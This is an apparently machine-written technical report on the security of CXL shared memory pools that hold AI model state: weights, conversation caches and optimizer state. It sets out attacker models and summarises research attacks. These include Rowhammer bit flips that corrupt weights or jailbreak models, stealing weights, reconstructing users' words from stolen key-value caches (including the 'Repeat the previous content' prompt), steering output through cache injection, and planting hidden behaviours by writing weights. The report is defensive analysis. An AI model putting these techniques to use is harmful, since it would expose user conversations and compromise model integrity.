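# Security of CXL Memory Interconnects for AI Systems

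## What is CXL, and why would an AI system keep data in it?

Compute Express Link (CXL) is an open industry standard for connecting processors to accelerators and to memory. It lets a server use memory outside its own memory slots, whether on an expansion card, in a separate box in the rack, or in a pool that serves many machines. Programs read and write that memory with the same instructions they use for ordinary memory. Intel donated the first specification in March 2019 and launched the CXL Consortium with eight other companies, including Alibaba, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

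CXL is useful to companies that run large AI models because the models need more memory than a server's slots hold, and much of the data they store sits idle for minutes at a time. But moving data out of the server also changes who can access it. Ordinary memory serves one machine and sits a few centimetres from its processor, while CXL memory sits behind a link, a controller that runs its own firmware, and sometimes a switch. In some designs, several servers can access the same device.

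### One read, step by step

A server's main memory consists of DRAM chips connected to the processor through a parallel interface called DDR. A processor package has room for a limited number of pins, and one DDR5 channel needs about 200 signal pins to carry 50 GB/s, according to *An Introduction to the Compute Express Link (CXL) Interconnect* (Das Sharma, Blankenship and Berger, 2023), a tutorial by engineers at Intel and Microsoft. CXL instead uses the wiring of PCIe, the serial connection that already links graphics cards and disks to the processor. A sixteen-lane port moves 64 GB/s in each direction over 64 pins.

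Suppose a program on a host (a server whose processor reads and writes CXL memory) reads one value stored in a CXL device.

1. The program's load instruction names a virtual address. The processor translates it into a host physical address, using tables that the operating system maintains, and checks that this program may read there.
2. The processor looks in its caches. If it finds the value, the read ends and nothing crosses the link.
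3. If not, the processor compares the physical address with the ranges that firmware or the operating system has set aside for CXL memory. An address in one of those ranges goes to the CXL port.
4. The port packs the request into a flit, the fixed-size unit in which CXL sends data. In the older format a flit has 68 bytes: two that identify the protocol, 64 of content and two of error-checking code.
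5. The flit crosses the link to the device. There the address decoder (HDM decoder), a set of registers, maps the host's physical address to a location in the device's own memory.
6. The device's memory controller reads the DRAM cells and sends back 64 bytes, one cache line. The stalled instruction resumes.

The processor checks permissions in the first step. The device then receives a physical address, and the decoder registers determine which memory cells that address leads to, so anyone who can write to those registers can redirect the read. When the processor writes a new value, the value usually stays in its cache until the cache evicts it, and until then the device holds an older value than the host does.

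### Protocols, devices and fabrics

CXL runs three protocols over the same wires. CXL.io, which every CXL device must support, is a version of PCIe. Hosts use it to discover and configure devices, and it also carries direct memory access, in which a device moves blocks of data without involving the processor. CXL.cache lets a device keep copies of host memory in its own cache. CXL.mem lets hosts read and write device memory, and the read described above used it.

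CXL groups devices into three types by the protocols they implement. Type 1 devices, such as smart network cards, use CXL.io and CXL.cache. Type 2 devices, which are accelerators with their own memory, use CXL.io, CXL.cache and CXL.mem. Type 3 devices, or memory devices, provide memory to hosts but don't cache host memory, so they need only CXL.io and CXL.mem. AI operators have so far used CXL almost entirely with Type 3 devices.

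The simplest arrangement connects one memory device to one host. CXL 2.0 added switches, which let several hosts draw on a set of devices. Each host sees a private tree containing only the devices assigned to it. The standard also lets a single device, called a multi-logical device, present itself as up to sixteen logical devices, each assigned to a different host. Das Sharma and colleagues explain that the switch, not the host, tags each request with the logical device it is for, according to the port the request came in on. All the hosts' traffic reaches the device over one physical link, so the device cannot work without a switch, as the CXL Consortium's *“Introducing the CXL 4.0 Specification” Webinar Q&A Recap* confirms.

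The fabric manager assigns memory to hosts. It may be software on a server, firmware in the switch or in a management chip, or a separate device. To assign memory, it sends a "bind" command naming the switch, a virtual bridge, a physical port and, where needed, a logical device. The switch checks that the port is free, records the new assignment and notifies the host, which treats the memory like a newly plugged-in card. The "unbind" command has a forced option that removes memory without the host's cooperation.

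Multi-headed devices do without the switch. They have several CXL ports, and each host plugs into its own. Myoungsoo Jung, chief executive of the Korean chip designer Panmnesia, told Mellor (2026), in *Panmnesia boosts CXL scale with fabric switching*, that these directly attached devices "stayed the norm" because people expected switches to add too much delay. (Jung's company makes switches, and disputes that expectation.)

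Version 3.0 added dynamic capacity devices, which can give memory to a host or withdraw it almost at once, without the host gaining or losing a whole logical device. It also added global fabric-attached memory, which lets one device serve up to 4,096 nodes. Switches tell the nodes apart by 12-bit identifiers. The fabric manager sets up the routes to the memory device, and individual hosts do not discover it through the usual configuration process.

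### Pooling and sharing

Product announcements use "pooling" and "sharing" loosely, but the difference is important for security. *CXL-ClusterSim* (2026), a simulator for CXL clusters, defines pooling as partitioning a device's memory into segments and assigning each segment to at most one host. It defines sharing as letting several hosts access the same physical range concurrently.

An operator can pool or share a 1 TB device among four hosts. Pooling might give each host 256 GB, and if every decoder and switch table is correct, no address available to one host reaches another host's portion. Sharing might map the same 140 GB of model weights into all four hosts. One device can do both at once, with some segments private and another shared. A pooled segment is exclusive only at a given moment, because pooling is meant to let the fabric manager reassign memory, and it can give the same cells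 to another host an hour later.

With sharing, unlike pooling, a host may go on using a stale cached copy after another host writes to the same memory. CXL 3.0 specifies a hardware remedy called back-invalidation, in which the memory device keeps a directory of which hosts hold each cache line. Suppose hosts 1 and 3 have both read line X, and host 4 requests an exclusive copy in order to write. The device signals hosts 1 and 3 to drop their copies, waits for both to confirm, records host 4 as the owner, and only then sends the data.

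This is hard to do at scale. *Memory Sharing with CXL* (Jain, Yeleswarapu and colleagues at AMD, 2024) considers a directory with an entry for every 64-byte line impractical for large memories, while a coarser directory triggers needless invalidations. The paper proposes hardware tracking for a small critical region and software rules for the rest. *Aquifer* (2026), a system that keeps snapshots of small virtual machines in CXL memory, starts from the observation that most existing processors and CXL devices support only version 2.0, which provides no coherence between hosts.

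So on most of today's hardware, sharing means that several hosts map the same memory cells and their programs follow an agreement about who writes when. The agreement keeps correct programs working correctly, but it does not stop a program that ignores it.

### Versions

The dates below come from *Introducing the CXL 4.0 Specification* (2025), a slide deck by the CXL Consortium's board. Speeds are in billions of transfers per second on each lane.

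| Version | Released | Speed | Added to reach | Added to security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | September 2019 | 32 GT/s | One host, directly attached devices | No link encryption yet |
| 2.0 | November 2020 | 32 GT/s | One level of switches; pooling | Device authentication; link encryption (IDE) |
| 3.0 | August 2022 | 64 GT/s | Several levels of switches; sharing with hardware coherence | IDE for the new 256-byte flits |
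| 3.1 | November 2023 | 64 GT/s | Fabric switches; host-to-host communication through memory | TSP |
| 3.2 | December 2024 | 64 GT/s | Better management of memory devices | Further security and compliance work |
| 4.0 | November 2025 | 128 GT/s | Bundled ports; longer links | No new mechanism; one port of a bundle controls IDE and TSP |

IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts traffic on a link and checks it for tampering. TSP (TEE Security Protocol) extends the protection of a confidential virtual machine to CXL memory. The processor shields such a machine's memory from the cloud operator's software. *Introducing Compute Express Link (CXL) 4.0*, the consortium's announcement of that version by Benavides and Wagh, mentions security improvements in its full title, but the changes it describes concern speed, bundled ports and the repair of failing memory.

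### What AI operators would put there

The data that make up a running or training model, its model state, include the weights, the key-value cache, and during training the optimizer state and checkpoints. The key-value cache (KV cache) grows fastest. A language model computes two sets of intermediate values, keys and values, for every token of a conversation, and stores them so as not to recompute them for each new word. The size is easy to work out:

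bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per value

The 2 stands for one key and one value. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At 2 bytes per value, it stores 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KiB, for each token, so a conversation of 131,072 tokens takes 40 GiB. The model's weights take about 140 GB at the same precision, which is less than the caches for four full-length conversations.

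That cache is idle while the user reads an answer. The operator can keep it in the scarce memory of the graphics processor (GPU), discard it and reprocess the whole conversation later, or move it somewhere cheaper. *A CXL Memory Rack for Multi-Turn LLM Serving* (2026) presents CXL memory as the place for cache blocks that no longer fit on the GPU but still need fast access. Alibaba's researchers built such a system, described in *Beluga* (2025). Its cluster of GPU servers reads and writes a shared memory pool through a commercial CXL switch. It clearly outperformed Mooncake, a system that moves caches between servers over a network.

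Weights suit a shared pool for a different reason. An operator writes them once and servers then only read them, so the coherence problem mostly disappears. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the first server to start a model publishes its weights to a pool, and other servers' GPUs copy them directly from there. In tests with an emulated pool, start-up times for six models fell from 57–85 seconds to 11–21 seconds. Loading weights was never the main delay, however. For one 7-billion-parameter model, it took 6.9 of 74.3 seconds. Reusing 34 MB of compiled code saved 27.2 seconds by itself, and preparing processes in advance saved more. The design therefore puts executable code in the pool alongside the weights, and every server that starts the model relies on both.

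Among AI applications, operators have the most experience using CXL with recommendation systems. These systems look up users and items in huge tables of numbers called embeddings, and Meta keeps part of this data in CXL memory. *Vistara*, Meta's account of its CXL hardware and software by Gholkar, Stojkovic and colleagues, reports up to 25% fewer servers for this kind of inference. For some machine-learning training and serving jobs, failures from running out of memory fell by half. Cost is a large part of the appeal. Meta fills its CXL cards with older memory modules from retired servers, at 13% of the cost per gigabyte of new local memory.

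### How much slower it is

A read from local DRAM takes roughly 80 to 140 nanoseconds on an idle system. CXL memory is consistently slower in measurements, but the size of the gap varies, especially behind a switch. Gholkar and colleagues measured a directly attached expander. Guo, Shriver and Liu (2026), in *Building A CSFQ-Inspired Transport for Switched CXL Memory Pooling*, tested a pool behind an XConn switch. *CCCL* (2026), which describes a system that passes data between GPUs through a CXL pool, reports a test of another switched pool. The Beluga latency below is the figure quoted in *A Photonic-CXL Memory Appliance for Scalable KV Cache Management in LLM Inference* (2026).

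| Memory | Read latency | Bandwidth | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local memory, Meta server | 169 ns at 10% load, 234 ns at 60% | 497 GB/s | Gholkar and colleagues |
| Direct expander, same server | 269 ns at 10% load, 372 ns at 60% | 48 GB/s | Gholkar and colleagues |
| Pool behind an XConn switch | 220.5 ns | 47.2 GB/s | Guo and colleagues |
| Pool behind a switch | 3.1 times local memory | not comparable | *CCCL* |
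| Alibaba's pool behind a switch | 800–900 ns | not given | Beluga's developers |

The latencies measured through a switch vary by a factor of four, although all three teams used the same Intel measuring tool. The lowest is below both that of Meta's expander, which is connected without a switch, and the 250 ns that Das Sharma and colleagues estimated for a switched device. Different processors and devices presumably explain much of this variation, but it means that no single figure for "the latency of a CXL pool" is very reliable. Latency also rises under load. When Guo and colleagues nearly saturated a host's CXL adapter with other traffic, the time for a read rose from 230 ns to 1,624 ns.

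Many research papers imitate CXL with the memory of a second processor in the same server. *Equilibria* (Zhao, Gholkar and colleagues, 2026) found that real CXL memory at Meta was 27 ns slower than this substitute when idle and 37 ns slower at 30% load. That error is modest for performance work but could matter more for attacks that depend on fine timing.

Bandwidth is the harder limit for AI. A model that generates one token at a time for one user reads all its weights for every token, so reading 140 GB of weights over a 47 GB/s link would take about three seconds per token. The weights therefore go in the GPU's own memory, which delivers terabytes per second, and CXL memory holds the copy they were loaded from. A parked 40 GiB conversation, by contrast, loads in a little under a second at the same rate, and only once each time the conversation resumes. Meta's ordinary workloads follow the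 same pattern. In Zhao and colleagues' data, one application kept 101 GB in CXL memory and used just 3 GB/s of bandwidth to reach it. CXL memory tends to hold data that stays in place for a long time, which is convenient for operators but also makes the data easier for an attacker to find.

### What is running in 2026

Expanders that serve a single host are in production. *Vistara for Hyperscale Efficiency* (Gholkar and Maruf, 2026) describes Meta's standard configuration as 768 GB of local memory and 256 GB over CXL, and calls this the first reported deployment of CXL expansion at scale. Meta runs millions of servers, but that figure is for its whole fleet, not for machines with CXL memory. The machine-learning work reported in the paper is recommendation and similar inference on general-purpose servers. The deployment is therefore good evidence that CXL memory works in a large operation,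 but little evidence about how it would perform for conversation caches.

Cloud customers have had less access. Astera Labs (2025), which makes the controllers, announced in November 2025 that customers could evaluate CXL memory in a preview of Microsoft's Azure M-series virtual machines, which are aimed at large in-memory databases. Nearly a year later, *Composable memory helps Microsoft tackle the AI memory crunch* (Faye, 2026) quoted a Microsoft architect as saying in an interview that composable architecture "is happening or will happen in the next several years". The article describes the architect's team as scouting technologies that could make memory a shared resource across Azure.

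Pools exist mainly as prototypes and demonstrations. In December 2025 the CXL Consortium listed memory expansion as deployed, pooling as promising at the proof-of-concept stage, and sharing as work in progress. *CXL in Cloud Practice* (Berger, Kumar and colleagues) recommends that cloud operators follow the same order by making expansion robust, then prototyping small pools, then sharing selectively. *Proxics* (2026) says that both expanders and pools are entering large datacenters, but the detailed operator accounts, which come from Meta, are about expansion.

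In October 2026, Samsung and AMD presented a dynamic-capacity pool for AI inference. ServerNews' *Samsung и AMD представили CXL-пул DRAM для ИИ-инференса* (2026) reports Samsung's figure of a 38% shorter wait for the first token than with fixed memory allocation. Marvell and Penguin plan samples of a shared-memory server for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Marvell and Penguin Plan Shared-Memory Server Samples for 2027* (2026). But in an independent test, researchers at the University of Texas at Arlington had four real servers share one pool and found a steep software overhead that could hold back larger groups, as Downing's *Shared CXL memory pools come with steep software tax* (2026) reported in November.

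The age of the hardware also limits its protections. Almost all existing devices of this kind implement CXL 1.1 or 2.0, as *Proxics* notes, so they lack TSP, which arrived with 3.1. Meta's Vistara chip, which has the best-documented large deployment, complies with 2.0. Newer parts are close to release. Panmnesia had pre-release 3.2 switch chips in June 2026, and *Montage brings CXL 3.2 memory expansion to AI data centres* (Li, 2026) reported pilot production of a 3.2 memory controller in August.

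## How does a shared memory pool change who can reach model state?

An operator that moves model state from a server into a memory pool has to trust more hardware, more software and usually more people. How much more depends mainly on whether each host gets its own part of the memory or multiple hosts can access the same part.

### What has to work correctly

When a server keeps a model's weights in its own DRAM, protecting them depends on the processor enforcing the permissions in its page tables, the operating system or hypervisor filling in those tables correctly, the firmware setting up the memory controller properly, and nobody tampering with the machine. Another server has no direct route to the weights. It can request them over the network, but the first server's software or network card controls whether they are sent.

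In a pool, all of that must still hold, and more components must work correctly. The switched pool that Guo and colleagues tested has adapters at both ends of the link, a switch, a chassis of memory modules, and a separate management board for the fabric manager. Its software consists of the fabric manager, a driver on each host, and firmware in the controllers of the remote memory. That firmware sets each controller's identity on the fabric, initialises its address space, and processes the data passing through.

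| What must work correctly | Weights in the server's own memory | Weights in a pool |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system or hypervisor | This server's | This server's and, with sharing, that of every host that maps the weights |
| Assignment of memory | This server's operating system | Also the fabric manager and any software that gives it orders |
| Route to the memory | Wiring on the circuit board | Adapters, cables and often a switch with its own firmware |
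| The memory itself | Modules behind the processor's own controller | A separate controller with firmware and address decoders |
| People with physical access | Those who can open the server | Also those who can open the switch or the memory box |

Sharing makes the biggest difference. With pooling, correct decoders and switch tables keep a neighbouring host away from the weights, so its operating system matters little. With sharing, the neighbour's addresses lead to the weights by design, so an attacker needs to take over only one of the hosts. If each of 16 hosts independently had a 1% chance of compromise in a year, the chance that at least one fell would be about 15%. (Servers that run identical software tend to share the same flaws, so the real chances are not independent.)

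In *How Flexible is CXL's Memory Protection?* (2023), Stark, Markettos and Moore examined version 3.0 of the standard and concluded that it implicitly assumes trustworthy hosts and devices. They noted that this assumption is poorly suited to clouds that rent out whole servers, where the customer controls the operating system and may be malicious. They also criticised the standard for requiring changes to access rights to go through the fabric manager without defining an interface for requesting them. TSP has since addressed part of the trust problem on hardware that supports it.

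### Why the IOMMU does not protect a pool

Servers already use an IOMMU (input-output memory management unit) to restrict which memory can be reached by devices that aren't fully trusted. When a network card tries to read or write host memory by direct memory access, the IOMMU, which sits between the server's devices and its memory, checks the address against tables that the operating system maintains. It rejects the request if the operating system has not granted the card that range.

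In a CXL.mem read, the processor sends the request and the device answers. The IOMMU checks requests that devices initiate, so it has no part in this exchange. It can't stop a program from reading CXL memory that the operating system has mapped for that program, and it doesn't check that the device returned the right data.

Suppose hosts A and B share a memory pool, and B reads A's data. The request goes from B's processor through B's port to the memory device and never enters host A, so A's operating system can't block or log it. The only checks are B's page tables, which an attacker who controls B can rewrite, and any decoders and switch tables the fabric manager has set up.

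The IOMMU still matters for GPUs. Devices can reach CXL memory by direct memory access (*My CXL Pool Obviates Your PCIe Switch*, 2025), and in some AI systems GPUs copy data straight from the pool. A host's IOMMU can limit which addresses its own GPU can access, but it controls only where a device may write and doesn't check whether the contents are safe. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) took over a GPU and used it to corrupt driver data that the GPU was allowed to write. Because the driver trusted that data, they gained full control of the server with the IOMMU switched on. CXL 3.0 also lets accelerators send requests directly to other devices' memory, and Stark and colleagues found no standard way to protect those accesses.

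### Five attackers

The first attacker is another process or virtual machine on a host that uses the pool legitimately. It might belong to a different customer or be a compromised service. The second controls the operating system of another server attached to the same pool, after breaking in or renting the machine. The third is the fabric manager or operator, meaning anyone who controls how memory is assigned, including an outsider who has taken over the management server. The fourth is a device with malicious hardware or firmware, which could come from the factory or a later update. The fifth is someone with physical access, who can attach equipment to a cable or remove a memory module.

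The table assumes the data is unencrypted. It is based on how the hardware routes requests, not on attacks researchers have carried out on CXL pools.

| Attacker | Can read | Can change | Can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another process or virtual machine | Nothing, if the host maps the memory only for the right programs; otherwise the mapped region | The same data, if the mapping allows writing | Speed, by flooding the link; free space, by filling it |
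| Another host | With pooling, only its own part; with sharing, the whole shared region | The same data, if its access includes writing | Speed; shared data, by overwriting it |
| Fabric manager or operator | Memory it reassigns to a host it controls, if nothing clears the contents first | The same memory, by the same route | Everything, by withdrawing the memory |
| Malicious device or firmware | Everything it stores | Everything it stores, including by returning old values | Everything it stores |
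| Someone with physical access | Traffic on a tapped link; the contents of some removed modules | Traffic, with equipment inserted into the link | Everything, by unplugging it |

The first row depends entirely on the host's software. CXL grants access to hosts rather than processes (Peisert and Lowe-Power, 2026), so only the operating system isolates programs on an authorised host from one another.

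A fabric manager can be dangerous without handling any data, because it controls which memory an address leads to. A device has similar control. In the pool that *CMM-MP* (2026) describes, each device converts the host's address into a position in the pool, then uses a table to find which device and offset hold the data. Firmware that altered this table could send a host's reads to the wrong memory cells without any visible change on the host.

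The risk from physical access also depends on what the memory is made of. DRAM loses its contents soon after the power goes off. But a rack built entirely from DRAM is expensive, and *A CXL Memory Rack for Multi-Turn LLM Serving* favours devices that look like memory to the host but keep most of their data on solid-state drives. These drives keep their contents without power, so a stolen one could still contain conversations unless the device encrypts them.

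### Three AI systems that use a pool

Published AI systems on CXL pools mostly treat their hosts as trustworthy. That is reasonable when one company runs one service in one rack, but becomes a problem if an operator reuses the design for customers who don't trust each other.

Alibaba's *Beluga* connects up to 16 servers to an 8 TB pool that holds conversation caches. Each server reserves addresses for the whole pool when it starts, and programs can map all of it. Applications divide the pool by giving servers different offsets within this mapping, and share data by using the same offset. A buggy or hostile program with the full mapping can therefore access memory outside its server's share. The pool also carries control messages. A server looking for a cache block writes its request into a reserved slot, and an index server polls the slot and writes back an answer. A host that could write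 to the reply slots could presumably direct another server to the wrong block.

Beluga's developers tested the system on two servers with eight GPUs each. When every request could reuse a cached conversation, the average wait for the first token was 1.36 seconds with Beluga, compared with 13.0 seconds with the network-based Mooncake. The paper describes how to avoid reading stale data and make transfers faster, but the data path it describes includes neither encryption nor authentication between servers.

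Seagate's prototype, described by Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Composable CXL Memory as a Kubernetes-Native Shared Memory for LLM Serving*, separates programs more strictly. It uses Kubernetes, software that assigns programs to servers, to request regions of CXL memory on demand. A privileged service on each server creates a separate memory device for each allocation, so a program receives only the region assigned to it. But every program that attaches to a region can use everything in it. In the test, two servers mapped the same 512 GiB. The first program to attach sets up the directory of cached blocks inside the shared memory, and later programs join without any central service checking them.

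In Fan and colleagues' system, readers verify each block against a 32-bit checksum. The team found no mismatches across about 1.2 TB of writes, which is good evidence against accidental corruption. The checksum doesn't protect against an attacker, because it involves no secret. A program that can replace a block can also calculate the matching checksum. The team describes its work as a feasibility study and explicitly leaves out scheduling for multiple tenants.

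A third design stores part of the model itself. DeepSeek's Engram architecture gives a language model large lookup tables for short sequences of words. In *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) put such a table on one 256 GB memory card behind a switch. One process loads the table, and all the servers read from that copy. The servers only need to read, but the mapping described in the paper also allows writing.

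With the table in the pool, a 4-billion-parameter model generated 5,614 tokens per second, compared with 5,684 when the table was in local DRAM. DeepSeek had not released Engram weights, so the team performed the lookups but left the results out of the model's calculations. The experiment therefore supports the claim about speed but can't show how the model would behave with a damaged table. Engram picks table rows by hashing short word sequences, so altering the rows for one phrase should affect the model mainly when that phrase appears. Ordinary accuracy tests could easily miss such a change.

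### Weights

A compromised host that maps a shared 140 GB model could copy the weights to its own memory in about three seconds. Getting the copy out of the datacentre would take longer, but the pool would have removed one obstacle by giving the host access to the weights. A thief could then run the model without paying for its training, which can be very expensive, study it for weaknesses, or remove its safety training.

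Losing the pooled copy is less serious. Servers that have already loaded the weights into GPU memory can keep running while the operator reloads the pool from storage. New servers would start more slowly until the reload finishes. An Engram table is an exception because the model reads it for every token.

Silent alteration could affect every server that loads the shared copy. How much harm a single changed bit does depends on its position. Many models store weights in a 16-bit format known as FP16, in which

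value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction/1024)

The exponent has five bits, and the top one counts for 16. Changing it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. Changing the lowest bit of the fraction barely changes the weight.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated both cases on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU that is also available in clouds. The attack used Rowhammer, which flips bits in DRAM by rapidly and repeatedly accessing nearby rows. The attacker and the victim took turns on the same GPU, with its error correction switched off. For each bit flip, the researchers made 50 attempts on each of five image-recognition models and reported the worst result.

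Two of the four bit flips the attackers tried hit the top exponent bit, and one of these reduced the models' average accuracy from 71.3% to 0.08%. The other two landed in the fraction and had almost no effect. The attackers moved the victim's data by random distances, and eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of the models' accuracy on average, so they did not have to find an especially important weight. The study did not include language models. The same attack produced no flips on an A100, a datacentre GPU with a different type of memory.

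The GPUBreach attack could do more than make a model fail in an obvious way. By flipping bits in the GPU's own page tables, Lin and colleagues gained access to all its memory, again with error correction off. They extracted a language model's weights. They also changed one branch instruction in NVIDIA's library of matrix routines, which reduced image models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero while the weights stayed intact. Checking only the weights would miss that change. Any pool that stores compiled code beside the weights, as Kim and colleagues' start-up system does, needs to protect both. Lin and colleagues also cite earlier work that used bit flips to jailbreak language models, making them ignore their safety training.

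NVIDIA had recommended error correction as the main defence, but *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, September 2026) showed that it was not enough. With correction off, their improved method produced between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four GPU models, up from 16 in GPUHammer. With correction on, an A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each error left the GPU unusable until a reset. The team also gained higher privileges. Three flips in one protected group can defeat the correction code. When the GPU detects a double flip, it keeps using the bad data for about 10 milliseconds before stopping the program.

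All three studies attacked memory on GPUs, so they don't establish whether an attacker could cause similar flips in pooled DRAM. If one could, the effect on a model should be the same, because the GPU calculates with whatever weights it receives. An attacker with write access to a shared pool wouldn't need Rowhammer, because they could replace any number of weights with values of their choice, perhaps to install a hidden behaviour that leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged. Error correction would not detect the changes, because the memory controller generates a valid code for every write.

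### Conversation caches

Theft of a key-value cache harms users more than the model's developer. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) showed in *Shadow in the Cache* that an attacker can often reconstruct the user's words from the numbers in the cache. They assumed that the attacker has the unencrypted cache and knows the model's weights. They consider this realistic because services that need high speed deliberately move caches to unprotected memory.

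The model computes each attention key by multiplying a token's representation by a weight matrix, so someone with the key and the matrix can try to reverse the multiplication and recover the representation. This simple method generally works only for the first layer, and only when the multiplication preserves enough information. Many newer models compress their keys, which usually prevents this.

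The second method, which they call a collision attack, works on any layer:

1. The attacker starts at the first unknown token and lists likely candidates.
2. For each candidate, the attacker runs the model on the text recovered so far plus that candidate, which produces a new cache entry.
3. The attacker compares this entry with the stolen one. A wrong token usually gives a large distance, while the right one stands out with a much smaller distance.
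4. The attacker adds the matching token to the text and moves on to the next position.

Luo and colleagues tested this attack on seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 samples from real chats. They scored the recovered text by how close its meaning was to the original, with 1 as the best score. Scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.92 when they had the target's exact weights and used a fixed threshold for what counts as a match. The attack became much stronger when they calibrated the threshold by sending known prompts to the model and observing the resulting caches. The table shows results for the calibrated attack, using the cache of only one layer in each case.

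| Target model | Weights the attacker has | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | The same model's | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | The same model's | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B | The original model's, before fine-tuning | 0.894 | 0.258 | 0.762 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-7B's | 0.075 | 0.062 | 0.060 |

The attack fails unless the attacker has closely related weights, so keeping the weights secret offers some protection against outsiders. It doesn't protect users from an operator that has the weights, and it does little against a compromised server in the same cache pool. Servers can reuse each other's caches only if they run the same model, so the compromised server already has the exact weights the attack needs.

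Such a server could also skip the search. In a third attack, Luo and colleagues loaded a stolen cache into the model and added the instruction "Repeat the previous content." The model often revealed the gist of the conversation, with an average score of 0.58. This attack needs the caches of all layers, while the collision attack needs only one layer's cache.

None of these experiments used CXL memory, but this matters little for the result because the methods need only the cache's contents. Model size is the more important limitation. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, and testing each guess would take more compute on a larger one.

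An attacker who can write to the cache can influence the answer without changing the user's prompt or the model's weights. In *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, Ganesh, Iyer and Ananthan (2025) replaced part of an active cache with one computed from text on another topic. They varied the timing, amount and layers of the replacement across 324 configurations of the Qwen 3 models. They found that it could steer the text that followed off topic, while the user would still see the original prompt.

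*CacheTrap* (2025) describes an attack that needs only one temporary bit flip in the cache. The attacker first spends minutes searching for positions where a change has a large influence, concentrating on the last token before the model begins its answer. A flip there can push the model towards a wrong classification that the attacker has chosen. The cache soon disappears and the weights never change, so the attack may leave little evidence.

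These attacks require access that an ordinary customer does not have, as *HijackKV* (2026) notes. *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?* (2025), which studies changes to the cached keys, lists compromised software and misconfigured shared systems among the ways an attacker could get it. A shared CXL pool makes this access easier to get, because write access on any attached host may be enough. The damage can also spread between users, because services often reuse one cached copy of a common opening, such as the operator's standing instructions, for many conversations. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (2026) cites work by Yamamoto and Matsuura on flipping bits in these shared blocks.

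Comparing answers does not reliably detect tampering. When Fan and colleagues ran ten prompts with and without their CXL cache, only six produced identical text, even though they had set the model to always choose its most likely next word. They attribute the other four to harmless rounding differences between GPUs, which an operator would have trouble distinguishing from an attack.

Losing the cache mostly causes delay, provided the service still has the conversation text and can process it again. For a prompt of about 32,000 tokens, Fan and colleagues measured 11.8 seconds to the first token when the model recomputed everything and 0.32 seconds when it used the pool. If a shared pool failed under heavy load, many users would need this recomputation at once, and the GPUs might not keep up.

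### Optimizer state and checkpoints

Training produces state that lasts much longer than a conversation, since a large training run can continue for weeks. Adam, a widely used training method, keeps two running averages for every weight. One is of recent gradients, which show how to change the weight to reduce the model's error, and the other is of their squares. A common setup stores both averages and a master copy of the weight at 4 bytes each, which comes to 12 bytes per weight, or 840 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model. The program updates these values at every step and regularly saves a checkpoint from which it can resume.

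The experiments on caches and weights described above all concern finished models, so the risks to training are inferences from how training works. Someone who steals a checkpoint gets the weights so far and, if it includes the optimizer state, can continue training smoothly from that point. If the training state is lost, the operator loses the work done since the last intact checkpoint, which may be hours on thousands of GPUs. The operator could lose much more if the only recent checkpoints were in the pool that failed.

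Alteration is harder to assess, because training can either repair a change or build on it. Training might correct a slightly wrong weight within a few steps, but a wrong optimizer value can last far longer. Adam divides each update by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, so an enormous average almost stops the weight from changing. With a typical setting, the average keeps 99.9% of its old value at each step. If one flipped exponent bit made a 32-bit average 2^128 times too large, it would take roughly 89,000 steps to return to normal.

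One frozen weight among billions would do no noticeable harm, but an attacker with write access could change many weights or alter the training data waiting in the same memory. Later checkpoints would include the damage, so restoring one would bring the problem back. To recover, the operator would need to know when the tampering began and still have a checkpoint from before then.

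## How well does CXL keep hosts and processes apart?

CXL separates hosts by controlling which memory their addresses reach. A host can't read or change a block of memory unless a route connects them, but once a route exists, the standard does little to limit what the host does there. Several tables define these routes, and the hosts themselves write some of those tables.

### The tables between a host and a block

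*CXL Boot to Bash*, a guide to Linux's CXL drivers, describes how an address gets from the processor to a memory device. Two decoders on the host's side choose where to send it next, and a third, inside the device, converts it to one of the device's own addresses. For example, if the host's range begins at 0x100000000 and a program reads 0x101234567, the device subtracts the start of the range and reads its location 0x1234567.

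The host's firmware or operating system sets up these decoders, so an attacker who controls the host can change them. In a pool, protection against a compromised host has to come from tables that the host can't write to.

| Table | Who writes it | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
| Page tables | The host's operating system or hypervisor | Which programs can use an address |
| Address decoders | The host's firmware or operating system | Which device an address leads to, and where in that device |
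| Switch bindings | The fabric manager | Which devices, or parts of devices, a host can reach |
| Extent list of a dynamic capacity device | The device, on the fabric manager's orders | Which blocks the host may use at the moment |
| Translation tables of global fabric-attached memory | The fabric manager | Which ranges each port on the fabric can reach |

*CXL Dynamic Capacity Device* (2024), which reproduces text from the standard, explains that the host sets up the decoders on a dynamic capacity device to cover the most memory the host could ever receive. The device keeps a separate list of extents, which are contiguous runs of memory that the host may use now. A host can therefore have working addresses for memory that belongs to another host, and only the device's enforcement of its list keeps the first host out.

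Global fabric-attached memory (FAM) has a translation table for each port, so the device must know which port sent a message. The first release of CXL 3.0 left the sender's number out of the reply that confirms a host has dropped its cached copy of some data. A correction followed within the month. The CXL Consortium's *Errata for the Compute Express Link Specification Revision 3.0* (2023) calls the missing field "required to make FAM device memory isolation secure" and leaves the security model to later updates.

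### Large blocks and short conversations

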